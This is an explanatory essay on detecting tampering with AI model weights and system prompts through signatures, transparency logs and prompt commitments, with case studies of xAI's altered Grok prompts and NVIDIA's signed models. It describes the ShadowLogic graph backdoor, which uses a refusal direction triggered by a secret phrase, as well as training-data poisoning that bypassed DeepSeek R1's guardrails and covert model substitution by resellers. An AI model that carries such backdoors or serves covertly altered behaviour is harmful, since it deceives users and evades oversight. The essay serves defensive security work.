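# Protecting AI model weights and system prompts from tampering with independent published records

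## How AI systems can be altered and what published records can show

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, consists mostly of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the model on a large amount of text, then store them in files. Some developers keep the files private and sell access to the model over the internet. Others post them on a model hub (Hugging Face is the best known), where anyone can download and run them. Whoever runs the model usually adds a system prompt, a set of instructions in ordinary language that the model receives before the user's messages. Security engineers call the thing being protected an artifact, whether it is a set of model files, a system prompt or a software image.

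Changing an AI system's weights or prompt changes how it behaves, and users may have no way of noticing. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) define the integrity of an AI system as its freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise its behaviour. They argue that integrity gets much less attention than confidentiality, which includes protecting the weights from theft. Their examples of harm range from making a model slightly less capable to making it write insecure code whenever it recognises an American government project.

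Google argued in October 2023, in an early case for signing models, that inspecting a model is not enough to establish whether someone has put bad behaviour into it, much as it is hard to find malware by taking a finished program apart. A user can answer the narrower question of whether the files are the ones the publisher meant to release. For that, the publisher has to state somewhere which files are genuine, and the user needs some reason to think that an attacker has not rewritten the statement as well.

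### Digests, manifests, signatures and trust anchors

Take a toy model of three files, each holding a scrap of text in place of real data. A digest, or hash, is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a common method, gives 64 characters however large the file is, and no one has published a way to find two different files with the same result. A manifest is a list of the artifact's files with the digest of each:

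| File | Contents | Digest begins |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | b | 3e23e816 |
| Configuration | hello | 2cf24dba |
| Tokenizer (the rules for cutting text into pieces) | abc | ba7816bf |

Now suppose an attacker changes the one byte in the weights file from b to c. The two letters differ by a single bit, but the new digest begins 2e7d2c03 and has no visible relation to the old one. A user who recomputes the three digests and compares them with the manifest sees that the weights have changed. The same check works on a real weights file with hundreds of billions of bytes.

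That is enough to catch a damaged download, but not to stop an attacker who can also edit the manifest, because the attacker can replace 3e23e816 with 2e7d2c03. On 20 February 2016, attackers broke into the website of Linux Mint, a free operating system, and pointed its download links at a version with a backdoor. ghacks' *Linux Mint hacked, ISO images compromised* reported that they also changed the checksum (here, another word for digest) on the site so that the hacked version would pass the check. A stronger digest method would not have helped because, as *Backdoored Linux Mint, and the Perils of Checksums* explains, anyone who can edit the download link can also edit the digest next to it.

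A publisher can sign the manifest so that others can detect changes to it. The publisher generates two matching keys, keeps the private one secret and gives out the public one. Only the holder of the private key can produce a signature on the manifest, and anyone with the public key can check it. If an attacker changes both the weights and the manifest, the existing signature no longer matches. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes an open format that works this way, with one signature over the whole manifest, so that the weights, configuration and tokenizer are verified together.

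The attacker can still generate a new key pair and sign the altered manifest with it. That signature is valid when checked against the attacker's public key, so the protection depends on which public key the user accepts. The accepted key is the trust anchor, meaning the key, certificate or name that a verifier accepts without further proof. Copying it from the same web page as the files adds very little protection, because an attacker who controls the page could have replaced the key as well.

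Many publishers sign the weights but leave the surrounding templates and settings out of the signed manifest, because people edit those files often. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works through these files, and concludes that signing the entire bundle and checking it when the model runs would prevent the attack by construction.

### Several records, separate credentials

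Linux Mint signed its digests and put the signed list on the download mirrors, but the download page neither mentioned the list nor explained how to use it. According to CNCF TAG Security's *Hacked Linux Mint*, an entry in a catalogue of such attacks, the intruders had access to the publishing infrastructure but not to the developers' keys, and hundreds of people downloaded the bad version. Anyone who had checked the signature against a public key obtained elsewhere would have seen the forgery.

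The website and the signing key belonged to different credential domains. A credential domain is everything that one stolen credential or one administrator can change. A publisher can extend this separation by stating the same digest or key in several places, called publication channels, each in its own credential domain. A verifier then compares the copies, and an attacker has to forge every copy the verifier checks.

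Four channels come up most often for AI systems. A signature is stored beside the files, and forging it requires the private key. A transparency log is a public record, usually run by someone other than the publisher, designed to let outsiders detect whether an old entry has been removed or altered. Hub metadata are the digests, dates and account names that a model hub shows for its files. Both the hub and anyone with the publisher's password can influence them. A DNS record is an entry in the internet's directory of domain names, where a domain's owner can post a key or a digest. Additional signatures, called DNSSEC, let a client detect forged answers.

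The number of channels is a poor measure of safety, because if a single administrator can change all four channels, an attacker needs only that administrator's password. A disagreement between two channels also does not show which one is right. It may mean an attack, or that someone at the publisher forgot to update the DNS record after a release. The sensible response in either case is to stop and ask, though users will learn to click past the warnings if too many are false alarms.

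The same thinking can apply inside a single channel. *Signing is for the bad days* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes The Update Framework, a design for software repositories that assumes someone will eventually break into the server. The key that has to stay online can only confirm that the list of files is still current. Adding a file or changing a digest requires a different key, which the publisher can keep offline. Changing which keys are trusted requires several more, which are kept "in safes in different buildings".

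### Nine threats

An attacker can step in at many points between the training of a model and the answer on a user's screen.

| Threat | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror tampering | A site that passes on copies alters them | A download mirror serves the toy model with c in place of b |
| Stolen publisher account | An attacker acts with the publisher's own login or token | A stranger finds a hub token in public code and uploads new weights |
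| Compromised hub | The hub's operator, or an intruder in its systems, changes what it serves | An intruder swaps the files and the digests on display |
| Insider change | Someone with legitimate access makes an unauthorised change | An employee adds a line to the live system prompt |
| Targeted copy | One victim gets a different version | One ministry downloads a backdoored model while everyone else gets the real one |
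| Impostor name | An attacker publishes under a name that looks trustworthy | A fake account offers "the official release" |
| Rollback to an old version | A server passes off an outdated genuine version as current | Users receive last year's model, with a flaw that the publisher has since fixed |
| Tampering before signing | The change comes first, and the publisher signs the result | Malware alters the weights on the machine that prepares the release |
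| Substitution at serving | The server runs something other than what the publisher released | A provider charges for a large model and answers with a cheap one |

Stealing an account may be the easiest of these attacks. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) cites researchers who found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face, and notes that some maintainers can change hundreds of models. This kind of attack has succeeded against ordinary software. In the Codecov case, listed in SLSA's *Supply chain threats*, an attacker used leaked credentials to put a malicious file into the storage from which users downloaded directly. SLSA also lists a researcher who set up mirrors for several popular package registries to show how easy mirror tampering would be.

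An attacker can impersonate a publisher without stealing a credential. On 7 May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found a repository on Hugging Face called Open-OSS/privacy-filter, which copied the page for a real OpenAI release almost word for word and added a program that stole passwords from Windows machines. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the repository reached first place in the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. The company thinks those numbers were almost certainly inflated, and 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the repository had names that looked machine-made. The function that fetched the malware was named "_verify_checksum_integrity". Checking digests does not protect users here, because the impostor's files match the impostor's manifest, so users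 have to know beforehand whose key to expect.

Altered copies sent only to selected users are hard to notice because almost everyone gets the genuine version. The Record's *Notepad++ hijacked by suspected state-sponsored hackers* reports that from June to December 2025, attackers redirected update traffic for selected users of Notepad++, a text editor with millions of users. I know of no reason the same method would not work with model files.

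A signature alone does not prevent rollback, in which an attacker substitutes an older version, because the older version's signature is still valid. Nesbitt mentions research from 2016 in which a hostile server could steer users to a vulnerable version of a program's source code even though its developers had signed every change. The Update Framework counters rollback with version numbers that only go up and statements of freshness that soon expire. The expiry also stops a server from withholding updates indefinitely.

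Insider changes and tampering before signing overlap, and both are a problem for anyone who relies on signatures. The backdoor in xz, a widely used compression tool, came from a maintainer whose job included preparing the release by hand. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders planted code in the company's build system that added malicious behaviour to each build. AI models can also be tampered with through their training data. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that later went into the training of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, and gave users a way past its safety guardrails. A developer can sign such a model in good faith, and the signature will be valid. Banerjee and Aarne consider poisoned training data the main danger. They also worry about an attacker training a bad model separately and swapping it in, and they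 recommend digests and signed checkpoints to protect against this swap.

A provider can substitute a different model when serving answers, after all checks on the model files are finished. Sharif, in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, observes that signatures cover stored model files but not a server's responses, while TLS, the encryption behind the padlock in a browser, covers only the download in transit. There is good evidence that substitution happens. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested 24 endpoints from three unofficial resellers of well-known models. At 11 of them (45.83%), the style of the answers did not match the advertised model. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues caution that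 a match with another model supports a claim of substitution but does not prove it. Occasional substitution is even harder to detect because, as *API-TAIL* (2026) points out, it cannot be seen in any single response.

### Prevention, detection and later proof

A published record can prevent an attack if software compares the AI system's files with the record before loading them, and refuses to load them if they differ. This protects only people whose software makes the check.

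Published records can help people detect tampering, though perhaps only after the damage is done. Meiklejohn and colleagues think that technical prevention is difficult, if not impossible, for many attacks on models, because the attacks rely on tricking people or on old, unsolved problems like malware. They propose borrowing from web security, where a public log lets website owners spot certificates they never requested. A publisher who reads a log of model signatures can likewise spot a signature that nobody at the company meant to make. If no publisher reads the log, an attack can be recorded there without anyone noticing. A log also lets users check that they have the same version as everyone else, rather than a copy altered to target them.

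Signatures and published records can help prove who did what when a change is later disputed. A signer cannot easily disown a signature, so a user who kept the tampered file and its signature can show both to a court or a journalist. This evidence seems most valuable against senior executives, because prevention is weakest against them. Banerjee and Aarne point out that they can often override security controls. A dated public record makes it hard to deny that the change took place, although the company can still claim that a thief had the key.

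### Why weights and prompts need different treatment

Digests suit model weights because weights are large and don't change between releases. Meiklejohn and colleagues timed hashing and signing on a machine with 128 virtual processors. Llama-3.1-8B, at about 30 gigabytes, took about one second to hash. Llama-3.1-405B, at 2,276 gigabytes, took 1,941 seconds, or about 32 minutes, mostly because the files no longer fit in memory and the disk became the bottleneck. Signing added well under a second in each case. Half an hour per release is easily manageable for a publisher, but a user who restarts a very large model every day might be tempted to skip the check.

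Many companies keep their weights secret. They can publish a digest, which commits them to one version, but outsiders have no file to check it against until an auditor or a court obtains access. When weights are openly available, people who run the model on their own computers typically use a quantized copy, which stores the numbers at lower precision to save space. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) points out that a signature on the original weights does not show which quantized copy to accept, and that repeating the conversion on another machine can give different bytes.

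A system prompt is short enough to publish in full, so anyone can read it and see what changed. But it changes often. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, compared the prompts Anthropic published for two Claude releases ten weeks apart and found, among other changes, a much longer section on child safety and a new one on eating disorders. The published text left out the descriptions of the tools Claude can use, which also go into the model. Anthropic states in *System prompts* that it publishes one version of the core prompt for current models, used in some chats with web search turned off, and that other chats use unpublished versions.

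Even if a publisher releases only a digest of a secret prompt, outsiders may be able to work out the prompt. If it differs from a known prompt by one sentence, they can try likely sentences until the digest matches, so the publisher has to add secret random text before computing the digest. Digests also change when servers assemble part of the prompt at run time. A prompt that contains today's date has a new digest every day, and one that includes a user's settings has a different digest for each user. The publisher can sign the fixed parts and the rules for combining them, but outsiders still need a way to check whether the server followed those rules.

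## Grok's altered system prompt and xAI's published copies

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok, which has its own website and also replies to people who mention it on the social network X. Three times in 2025 the company traced bad behaviour by Grok to its system prompt. In February and May it blamed employees who had acted without approval. It began posting its prompts publicly after the May incident, but in July a line that xAI itself named as a cause of antisemitic replies turned out to be missing from the public copies.

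### The February and May changes

In February 2025, X users discovered an instruction in Grok's prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". They could find it because xAI did not try to hide the prompt. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports cofounder Igor Babuschkin's explanation that an xAI employee who had come from OpenAI made the change without asking anyone, and that the company reverted it once people complained. Babuschkin thought this showed that "the system is working as it should". His claim has some merit, since users caught the change by reading the prompt.

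The May change was more noticeable. At about 3:15 am Pacific time on Wednesday 14 May, someone at xAI edited the prompt of the bot that replies to posts on X, telling it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI normally required a colleague to review such edits, but this person bypassed the review. For several hours, Grok answered unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that courts and journalists have widely disputed. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* quotes one such reply to someone who had asked about a baseball player's salary. Newsday (2025) reports that Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist, posted a photo from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and got a reply on the same subject. Golbeck concluded that someone had hard-coded the answer, because chatbots normally vary what they say and Grok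 kept making nearly identical points.

By Thursday the remarks had stopped and someone had deleted many of the replies. Late that day, nearly two days after the change, xAI posted an explanation, reprinted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where developers share code and track changes. It also promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

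xAI's explanation left out the employee's name and the text of the change. Grok told some users that its prompt had instructed it to accept the "white genocide" narrative as real, but *Grok’s Fixation on South Africa* warns that a chatbot's account of its own instructions is not reliable. Kröger and Barkett (2025) could not include the altered prompt in their experiments for *Don't Change My View*, a study of how to detect political steering, because xAI had never released it. When Grok later cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust, xAI attributed that to the same unauthorised change, and outsiders had no text to check the explanation against. In July, a group of American lawmakers was still asking which checks xAI had introduced (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025).

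### The line missing from GitHub

At about 11 pm on 7 July 2025, xAI updated code upstream of Grok's reply bot. Over the next 16 hours, the bot praised Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that the update had unexpectedly brought in instructions the company no longer intended to use. Its engineers ran experiments to find the lines responsible and named three, one of which described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".

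Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this line appears nowhere in the history of the prompts xAI had published. Willison had already tried to work out the cause from the GitHub copy. The best guess at that stage, recorded in *55 posts tagged "system-prompts"* (Willison, 2026), was a different line, which told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. If xAI's account is right, people who went to GitHub for an explanation were reading the wrong text. Willison also quotes the developer Ian Bicking, who doubted that a prompt could fully explain the behavior, since a small change of wording does not turn other companies' models into Nazis. The objection seems fair, because even a complete record of the prompt would not show how much Grok's training was to blame.

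The missing line points to two weaknesses in xAI's remedy. xAI's staff posted the copies by hand, which Willison called "clearly not adequate for the job". He asked for a repository that updates whenever a new prompt goes live. The public copy can go out of date if staff forget to update it. They may also not realize it needs updating when the new text arrives through a change to other code, as it did in July.

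Automatic copying would solve the problem of staff forgetting to update the public copy, but xAI would still control both that copy and the live prompt. GitHub is a separate company, but it hosts whatever xAI's staff upload. An employee who wants to change the prompt secretly can leave the public copy as it is, and one with enough rights over the repository can rewrite its history. The dates in the history are not independent evidence either, because the person making a change can set them. Willison did this openly when he turned Anthropic's page of old prompts into a repository with "fake git commit dates" to make the changes easier to browse.

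The repository did show the public changes that xAI wanted people to see. Later in July, Willison and others noticed that the new Grok 4 model sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. xAI changed the prompt and published the new instruction on GitHub, which told the model to answer from independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI.

### Templates and inserted text

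xAI describes the repository as holding prompts for its chat assistant and for the bot on X. Most of the files are templates in a language called Jinja. A template is fixed text with named slots, or variables, which a server fills in for each conversation with things like the date or the user's settings.

When a company publishes a prompt template, outsiders still can't see the text that fills its slots. Suppose the template has a normally empty slot called "extra instructions". An employee could fill it with a paragraph about South Africa, and the published template would still match the live one exactly, with the same digest. I don't know whether the May change worked this way. The July failure was at least similar, since the harmful lines reached the model from outside the published files.

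Other AI services also commonly insert text into prompts. In August 2025 Willison asked OpenAI's GPT-5 for the current date through its API, the interface that programs use, without supplying a date, and it answered correctly. When he added a system prompt telling it to speak French, it gave the date in French, so a hidden prompt apparently remained alongside his. *AgentProv* (2026) reports a scan of 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many model providers. It found that 44% of them deviated from the model's official chat template, the rules for turning a conversation into the model's input. Some of those endpoints were injecting hidden system prompts, though a deviation can also be more innocent.

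### What xAI and Anthropic have published since

When xAI made its promise in May 2025, Platformer called it a welcome step "if the company sticks with it". xAI kept the promise for some months. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency*, a comparison from November 2025, credits xAI with regularly releasing the full text of its prompts. Of the other seven companies compared, it lists only Anthropic as publishing prompts for its leading models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and three Chinese developers published none.

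The updates then seem to have stopped. By the end of May 2026, *grok-prompts*, a page on the open-source project tracker SourcePulse, dated the last change to six months earlier and rated the maintainers "inactive". In April 2026, Willison described Anthropic as the only major lab that publishes the prompts of its chat products. xAI released the source code of its coding agent, Grok Build, in July 2026, including the main system prompt, but Willison (2026) notes that the whole codebase arrived as a single change with no earlier history. I have found no evidence that xAI had resumed updating the original repository by December 2026, so it is safest to treat it as an archive.

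| | xAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Began publishing | May 2025 | August 2024 |
| Where | GitHub repository | Page on its own website |
| Products covered | Grok's website, its features and bot on X, and text added to API requests | Claude's website and mobile apps |
| Known gaps | The altered May prompt and the lines blamed in July | API prompts and descriptions of tools |
| Latest known change | About November 2025 | August 2026 or later |

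Anthropic's archive has been more durable. It also contains material that people would probably find suspicious in a leak. In August 2026, Willison quoted a passage from the Claude Opus 5 prompt about the US government's export controls on two other Claude models. In it, Anthropic tells Claude to confirm the events accurately, keep its opinions to itself and point users to Anthropic's own statement. Like xAI's employee in February 2025, Anthropic is instructing its model on how to discuss a political matter in which the company has a stake. Because the text is public, readers can judge whether the instruction is fair.

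Still, Anthropic's page has the same weakness as xAI's repository, because the company alone decides what to post and how to date it. The oldest prompts are dated July 2024, a month before the Future of Life Institute says publication began, so Anthropic seems to have posted them after they were in use. This isn't sinister, but readers have to rely on Anthropic's word for when each prompt was live.

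Unannounced changes matter even when nobody has broken a rule. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, asked chatbots to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist argument from 0 to 100. In late October and early November 2025, Grok 4's website gave scores from 10 to 92. When they repeated the test on 8–11 November, it gave scores of about 70 to 75, while the API version averaged 24.8 both times. Musk had just shared a post about an update to Grok's system prompts, but Scarso and colleagues found no official documentation of any change. Either a new prompt or a switch to a different model under the same name would explain why only the website's scores changed, and they say they do not know the cause.

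### What a checkable prompt record needs

A better record would start with the exact text, in a fixed encoding. Two prompts that look identical on screen can have different digests. The SHA-256 digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, but with an invisible line break at the end of the word, it begins 5891b5b5. Windows and Linux mark line breaks differently, and some accented letters can be stored in two ways. The publisher therefore has to specify an encoding, usually UTF-8, and rules for line breaks and accents, or people will keep mistaking copy-and-paste errors for tampering.

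The record also needs one digest for the template and another for each block of text that can fill a slot. Short slots need only a rule, such as that the date slot may contain only a date. Free-text slots are more dangerous, so the company should list the digest of every passage it allows there, except text supplied by the user. The software should calculate these digests at the last step before the text enters the model. If xAI had checked only the files in its repository in July 2025, it would have missed the old instructions, because they came in through other code.

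Each entry should state which product it applies to. Scarso and colleagues found in February 2026 that Grok 4.1 Fast gave the ethnonationalist argument an average of 75.0 through the API and 5.5 on the web. A user of either product would learn very little from a prompt published for "Grok 4.1". Companies also test several prompts at once on different groups of users, and each version then needs its own entry.

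The timestamp on each published prompt should come from someone other than the publisher. A public transparency log can provide it, along with evidence that nobody has removed an earlier entry. The log should hold versions of the prompt rather than whole conversations, because a conversation branches when a user edits an earlier question or asks for a new answer. *VCT* (2026), a design for verifiable chat transcripts, has to allow these branches, but in an ordinary log, two conflicting histories would suggest that the operator was cheating.

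The company should log each prompt change as part of deployment. If logging is only a step in code review, anyone who bypasses the review, as happened with the May 2025 change, also bypasses the log. It would be better for the server to load a new prompt only after receiving a receipt from the log. An employee would then have to either log the change or also tamper with the server's software, and tampering would ideally require someone else's permission.

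The last requirement, and by far the hardest, is a link between the record and the running system. A company could log a respectable prompt and run a different one. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) includes a cheaper system prompt among the substitutions that customers cannot detect from the visible text when they are rare. TOPLOC can catch a changed prompt by taking fingerprints of the model's internal calculations, but *From Models to Services* (2026) points out that it works only if the provider cooperates. Special hardware can attest to what software a server has loaded, but this also requires the provider's help.

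### Testing the prompt from outside

Without that help, outsiders can look for changes in the chatbot's answers. Kröger and Barkett adapted a statistical test that Levin and colleagues had designed to detect copied prompts. On two occasions, they ask the chatbot the same questions several times each, and they convert every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They average the numbers for each occasion and measure how similar the two averages are. Then they repeatedly shuffle each question's answers between the two groups to see how often chance alone produces averages at least that far apart. If this happens less than 5% of the time, they conclude that something has changed.

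The test flagged all 37 comparisons in which Kröger and Barkett had altered Grok 4's published prompt and none of the 13 in which they had not. This result is limited because they used only one altered version, which gave Grok a conservative Christian outlook. In a separate experiment, they told models to let a belief in a conspiracy theory influence their answers without mentioning it, and the test was right at least 98% of the time.

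Someone who ran the test every day at a 5% threshold would expect a false alarm about every three weeks. Kröger and Barkett also warn that a typing error in the prompt can trigger the test. *AgentProv* found something similar with another test, which checks whether two sets of answers come from the same model. Adding a system message of one space changed the verdict for three of the five models tested. This sensitivity is useful for detecting a change, but it doesn't reveal whether the company changed the prompt, the model or some other setting.

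Investigators can put a published prompt into an API request and see whether the answers resemble those on the company's website. A close match is mildly reassuring, but a poor match is hard to interpret because the API may add hidden text of its own or run a slightly different model. I think these tests are best used to decide when to ask the company questions, which it would find harder to dismiss if it had already committed to a particular text.

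### Committing to a secret prompt

Some companies will want to keep a prompt private, perhaps because it describes an unreleased feature or lists tricks for spotting abuse, but it may not stay secret. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) advises developers to assume that any part of a prompt could become public and to leave out whatever they would not want exposed. A company that follows this advice has less to lose by publishing the whole prompt. A company that still wants secrecy can commit to the exact text in a way that lets others check it later.

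Publishing a bare digest of a secret prompt might not keep the prompt secret, because outsiders such as journalists or competitors can test guesses against it. For example, if the prompt were a single letter and its digest began 2e7d2c03, anyone could compute the digests of a, b and c and find that c matches. If only one sentence of a real ten-kilobyte prompt is in doubt, a laptop can test a million candidates in about a minute.

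Adding a random value prevents this. Call the prompt p and the random value r. The company picks r at random, 256 bits long, and publishes

c = H(r, p)

where H is a digest method such as SHA-256 and c is called a commitment. To test a guess at p, an outsider would also have to guess r, and there are about 10^77 possibilities. When the company is ready to reveal the prompt, it releases r and p, and anyone can recompute c and compare. The company cannot swap in a more flattering prompt at that point, because it would need to find a different r and p with the same digest, which nobody knows how to do for SHA-256. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes a similar commitment for secret models, in which the provider publishes a value that ties it to one model without giving the model away.

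The random value should have a fixed length so that it is clear where it ends and the prompt begins. Otherwise "ab" followed by "c" and "a" followed by "bc" both become "abc", and the company could later claim either one. Each version of the prompt needs a new random value. If the company reuses one, outsiders can tell when it has gone back to an old prompt, and once it reveals the value for one version, they can start guessing the text of the other versions. The company can also commit to each section separately, which would let it reveal its instructions on elections, for example, while keeping its abuse filters private.

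If a user extracts a chatbot's prompt, a bare digest would let them confirm that it is genuine, but a commitment won't until the company releases r. The company might refuse to release r or say that it has lost it, so it would make sense to leave a copy of r and p with an auditor or a regulator. The European Union's code of practice for AI is a partial precedent. According to the Future of Life Institute, companies that sign it agree to include the system prompt in a report on each model. This gives a regulator the text, and a commitment in a public log would let the regulator check that it matches the prompt the company recorded at the time.

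### Which attacks the record would expose

Suppose xAI had kept such a record on 14 May 2025. An employee changes the prompt at 3:15 am, but the server won't load the new version without a log receipt. The employee has to either abandon the attack or log the change, which would show anyone watching the log that xAI updated the prompt in the middle of the night. They could also read the instruction about South Africa if the prompt were public. If it were secret, they would see only a new commitment, but xAI couldn't withhold the text without visibly refusing to open that commitment. Grok might still have spent hours talking about "white genocide", since someone would have to notice the entry and act on it.

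The record mainly helps to expose, after the fact, changes made by an insider or by an outsider using an employee's stolen password. It also helps detect a rollback to an old prompt, because dated entries show which prompt is meant to be current. This would have been useful in July 2025, when xAI's retired instructions came back. If an executive orders a change, the edit is authorised, but the public can still see its wording and date.

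It offers little protection against someone who controls the server's software and can feed the model text that never reaches the log. It also doesn't stop the company from giving one user a special prompt, or from replacing the model while leaving the prompt unchanged. And people who read a genuine prompt may not realise what it will do. xAI also blamed the line "Reply to the post just like a human" for the July posts, and few readers would have seen it as dangerous.

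## NVIDIA's signed models and the adoption of model signing

Model weights are easier to keep a record of than prompts, because a publisher can sign a release once and then leave it alone. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in the NGC Catalog, its model hub, since March 2025. According to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), this made NGC the first major hub to offer signatures at scale. But NVIDIA's instructions also send users to NGC for the certificate they need to check the signature. Someone who took over NGC might therefore be able to replace the model, the signature and the certificate together.

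### How OMS works

NVIDIA uses OpenSSF Model Signing, or OMS, the open format that puts one signature over a whole manifest. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, announced the first stable version of the software in April 2025. Signing and checking the toy model from earlier takes five steps:

1. The publisher's software hashes the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer. It can split a very large file into pieces and hash them separately, so that several processors share the work.
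2. It writes a manifest that pairs each file's path with its digest. Fixed rules for the layout ensure that the same files always give the same manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key.
4. It stores the manifest, the signature and any certificate in a small separate file, known as a detached bundle. The model files stay as they were, so the method works with any file format.
5. The user's software checks the signature, hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with the manifest.

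The last step would detect the altered weights file from the earlier example. An extra file in the folder also causes a mismatch, unless the user has told the software to ignore it.

The user still has to know whose signature to expect, and OMS supports three arrangements for this. The simplest is a key pair, where the user needs only a genuine copy of the publisher's public key. This suits machines without internet access, but the publisher has to reach every user when the key changes.

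A publisher can avoid that problem with a certificate chain. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular person or organisation. The user trusts one root certificate, whose owner signs certificates for the keys in everyday use. The publisher can then replace an everyday key without asking users to do anything. NVIDIA's procedure uses certificates.

The last arrangement uses a Sigstore identity, where the trust anchor is a name, such as an email address, and the login service that verifies it. The signer logs in, Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate, and the software records the signature in Sigstore's public log.

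Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the guide to the signing library, explains that a publisher can sign with the default settings, but there are "no sensible defaults" for verification. The user has to choose how to verify the signature, and a bad choice can make it worthless.

### Why the manifest has to cover every file

Weights are only numbers, and other files determine what the computer does with them. In some formats, including the widely used ONNX, a release contains a computation graph, which lists the calculations to perform and their order. In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) put a backdoor in the graph without changing the weights.

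They ran 100 harmless prompts and 100 harmful ones through two small models, Phi-3 mini and Llama 3.2 3B, and recorded the values inside each layer. They averaged these values separately for the two sets of prompts and picked the layer where the averages were furthest apart. If b is the average for the harmless prompts at that layer and h is the average for the harmful ones, they computed

v = α (b − h) / |b − h|

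where α sets the strength and is usually between 1 and 3. The direction v roughly separates requests that the model answers from requests that it refuses. Schulz and colleagues then added steps to the graph that use v to shift the model's internal values, but only after a secret phrase appears in the prompt.

Neither original model complied with any of the harmful prompts in a standard test set. When backdoored and given the secret phrase, Phi-3 complied with 62% of them and Llama with 70%. Responses took about 1.2% longer, or 5 milliseconds, which few users would notice.

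Schulz and colleagues warn that traditional model checksums don't catch this attack, which is true of checksums computed over the weights alone. OMS hashes whole files, including any file that holds the graph, so the altered model would fail the check as long as the publisher had included that file in the manifest. The researchers recommend signing the full graph and propose a public registry of graph digests for trusted releases, which would give users a second record to compare.

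The smaller files need signing too. An attacker who swaps the entries for "yes" and "no" in a tokenizer can reverse a model's one-word answers without touching the weights. A configuration file can make the loading software run extra code. The attack in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* works through templates, which publishers often leave unsigned. A publisher who signs everything has to sign again after correcting a typo in a template, which is a nuisance but much better than leaving the file open to tampering.

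### What NVIDIA's procedure protects against

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, a July 2025 post, gives four steps for verifying a model. Users install the open-source verification tool, download the model and its signature with NGC's command-line program, fetch NVIDIA's certificate from NGC's API, and run the tool, which prints "Verification succeeded" if everything matches.

NVIDIA's newer documentation, *Model Signature Verification*, covers NIM, the company's packaged software for running models. The user still fetches the certificate from the same API, but also has to find a 64-character profile ID, use it to look up which version of the model NIM runs, and download that version and its signature. The instructions end once the tool has verified this download, and don't include a step that makes NIM load the verified copy.

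An intruder who controls everything NGC sends to its users could sign altered weights with a new key and supply a matching certificate in NVIDIA's name, and the tool would report success.

The user can prevent this by pinning the certificate, which means keeping a known copy and refusing any other.

| What the attacker controls | User fetches the certificate from NGC each time | User has pinned the genuine certificate |
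|---|---|---|
| Model files | Check fails | Check fails |
| Model files and signature | Check fails | Check fails |
| Certificate only | Check fails even for genuine models | No effect |
| Model files, signature and certificate | Altered model passes | Check fails |
| Model files, signature and NVIDIA's private key | Altered model passes | Altered model passes |

NVIDIA's instructions don't describe how the company divides access within NGC, so it is unclear whether one stolen password would let an attacker change the files, the signature and the certificate. NVIDIA may well keep the certificate on a system that few employees can access, but users can't see this from outside. With pinning, they wouldn't have to guess.

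A saved copy of NVIDIA's certificate protects a user against later break-ins at NGC. Someone who first downloads the certificate during a break-in will pin the attacker's instead, so new users can check their copy against one from another source, such as a contact at NVIDIA or a colleague who saved it a year ago. NVIDIA could make this easier by publishing the certificate's digest somewhere that NGC's administrators can't edit. It would also need to announce replacement certificates there, because users whose pinned certificate stops working may otherwise accept whatever NGC sends them.

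CoSAI states that model signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious or compromised hub altering a model. That claim is too strong when the hub also distributes the certificate.

NVIDIA's post shows a "Signed" badge on the NGC page for Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature is NVIDIA's, so it shows that NVIDIA released the package, but users have to trust that NVIDIA started from Meta's genuine files.

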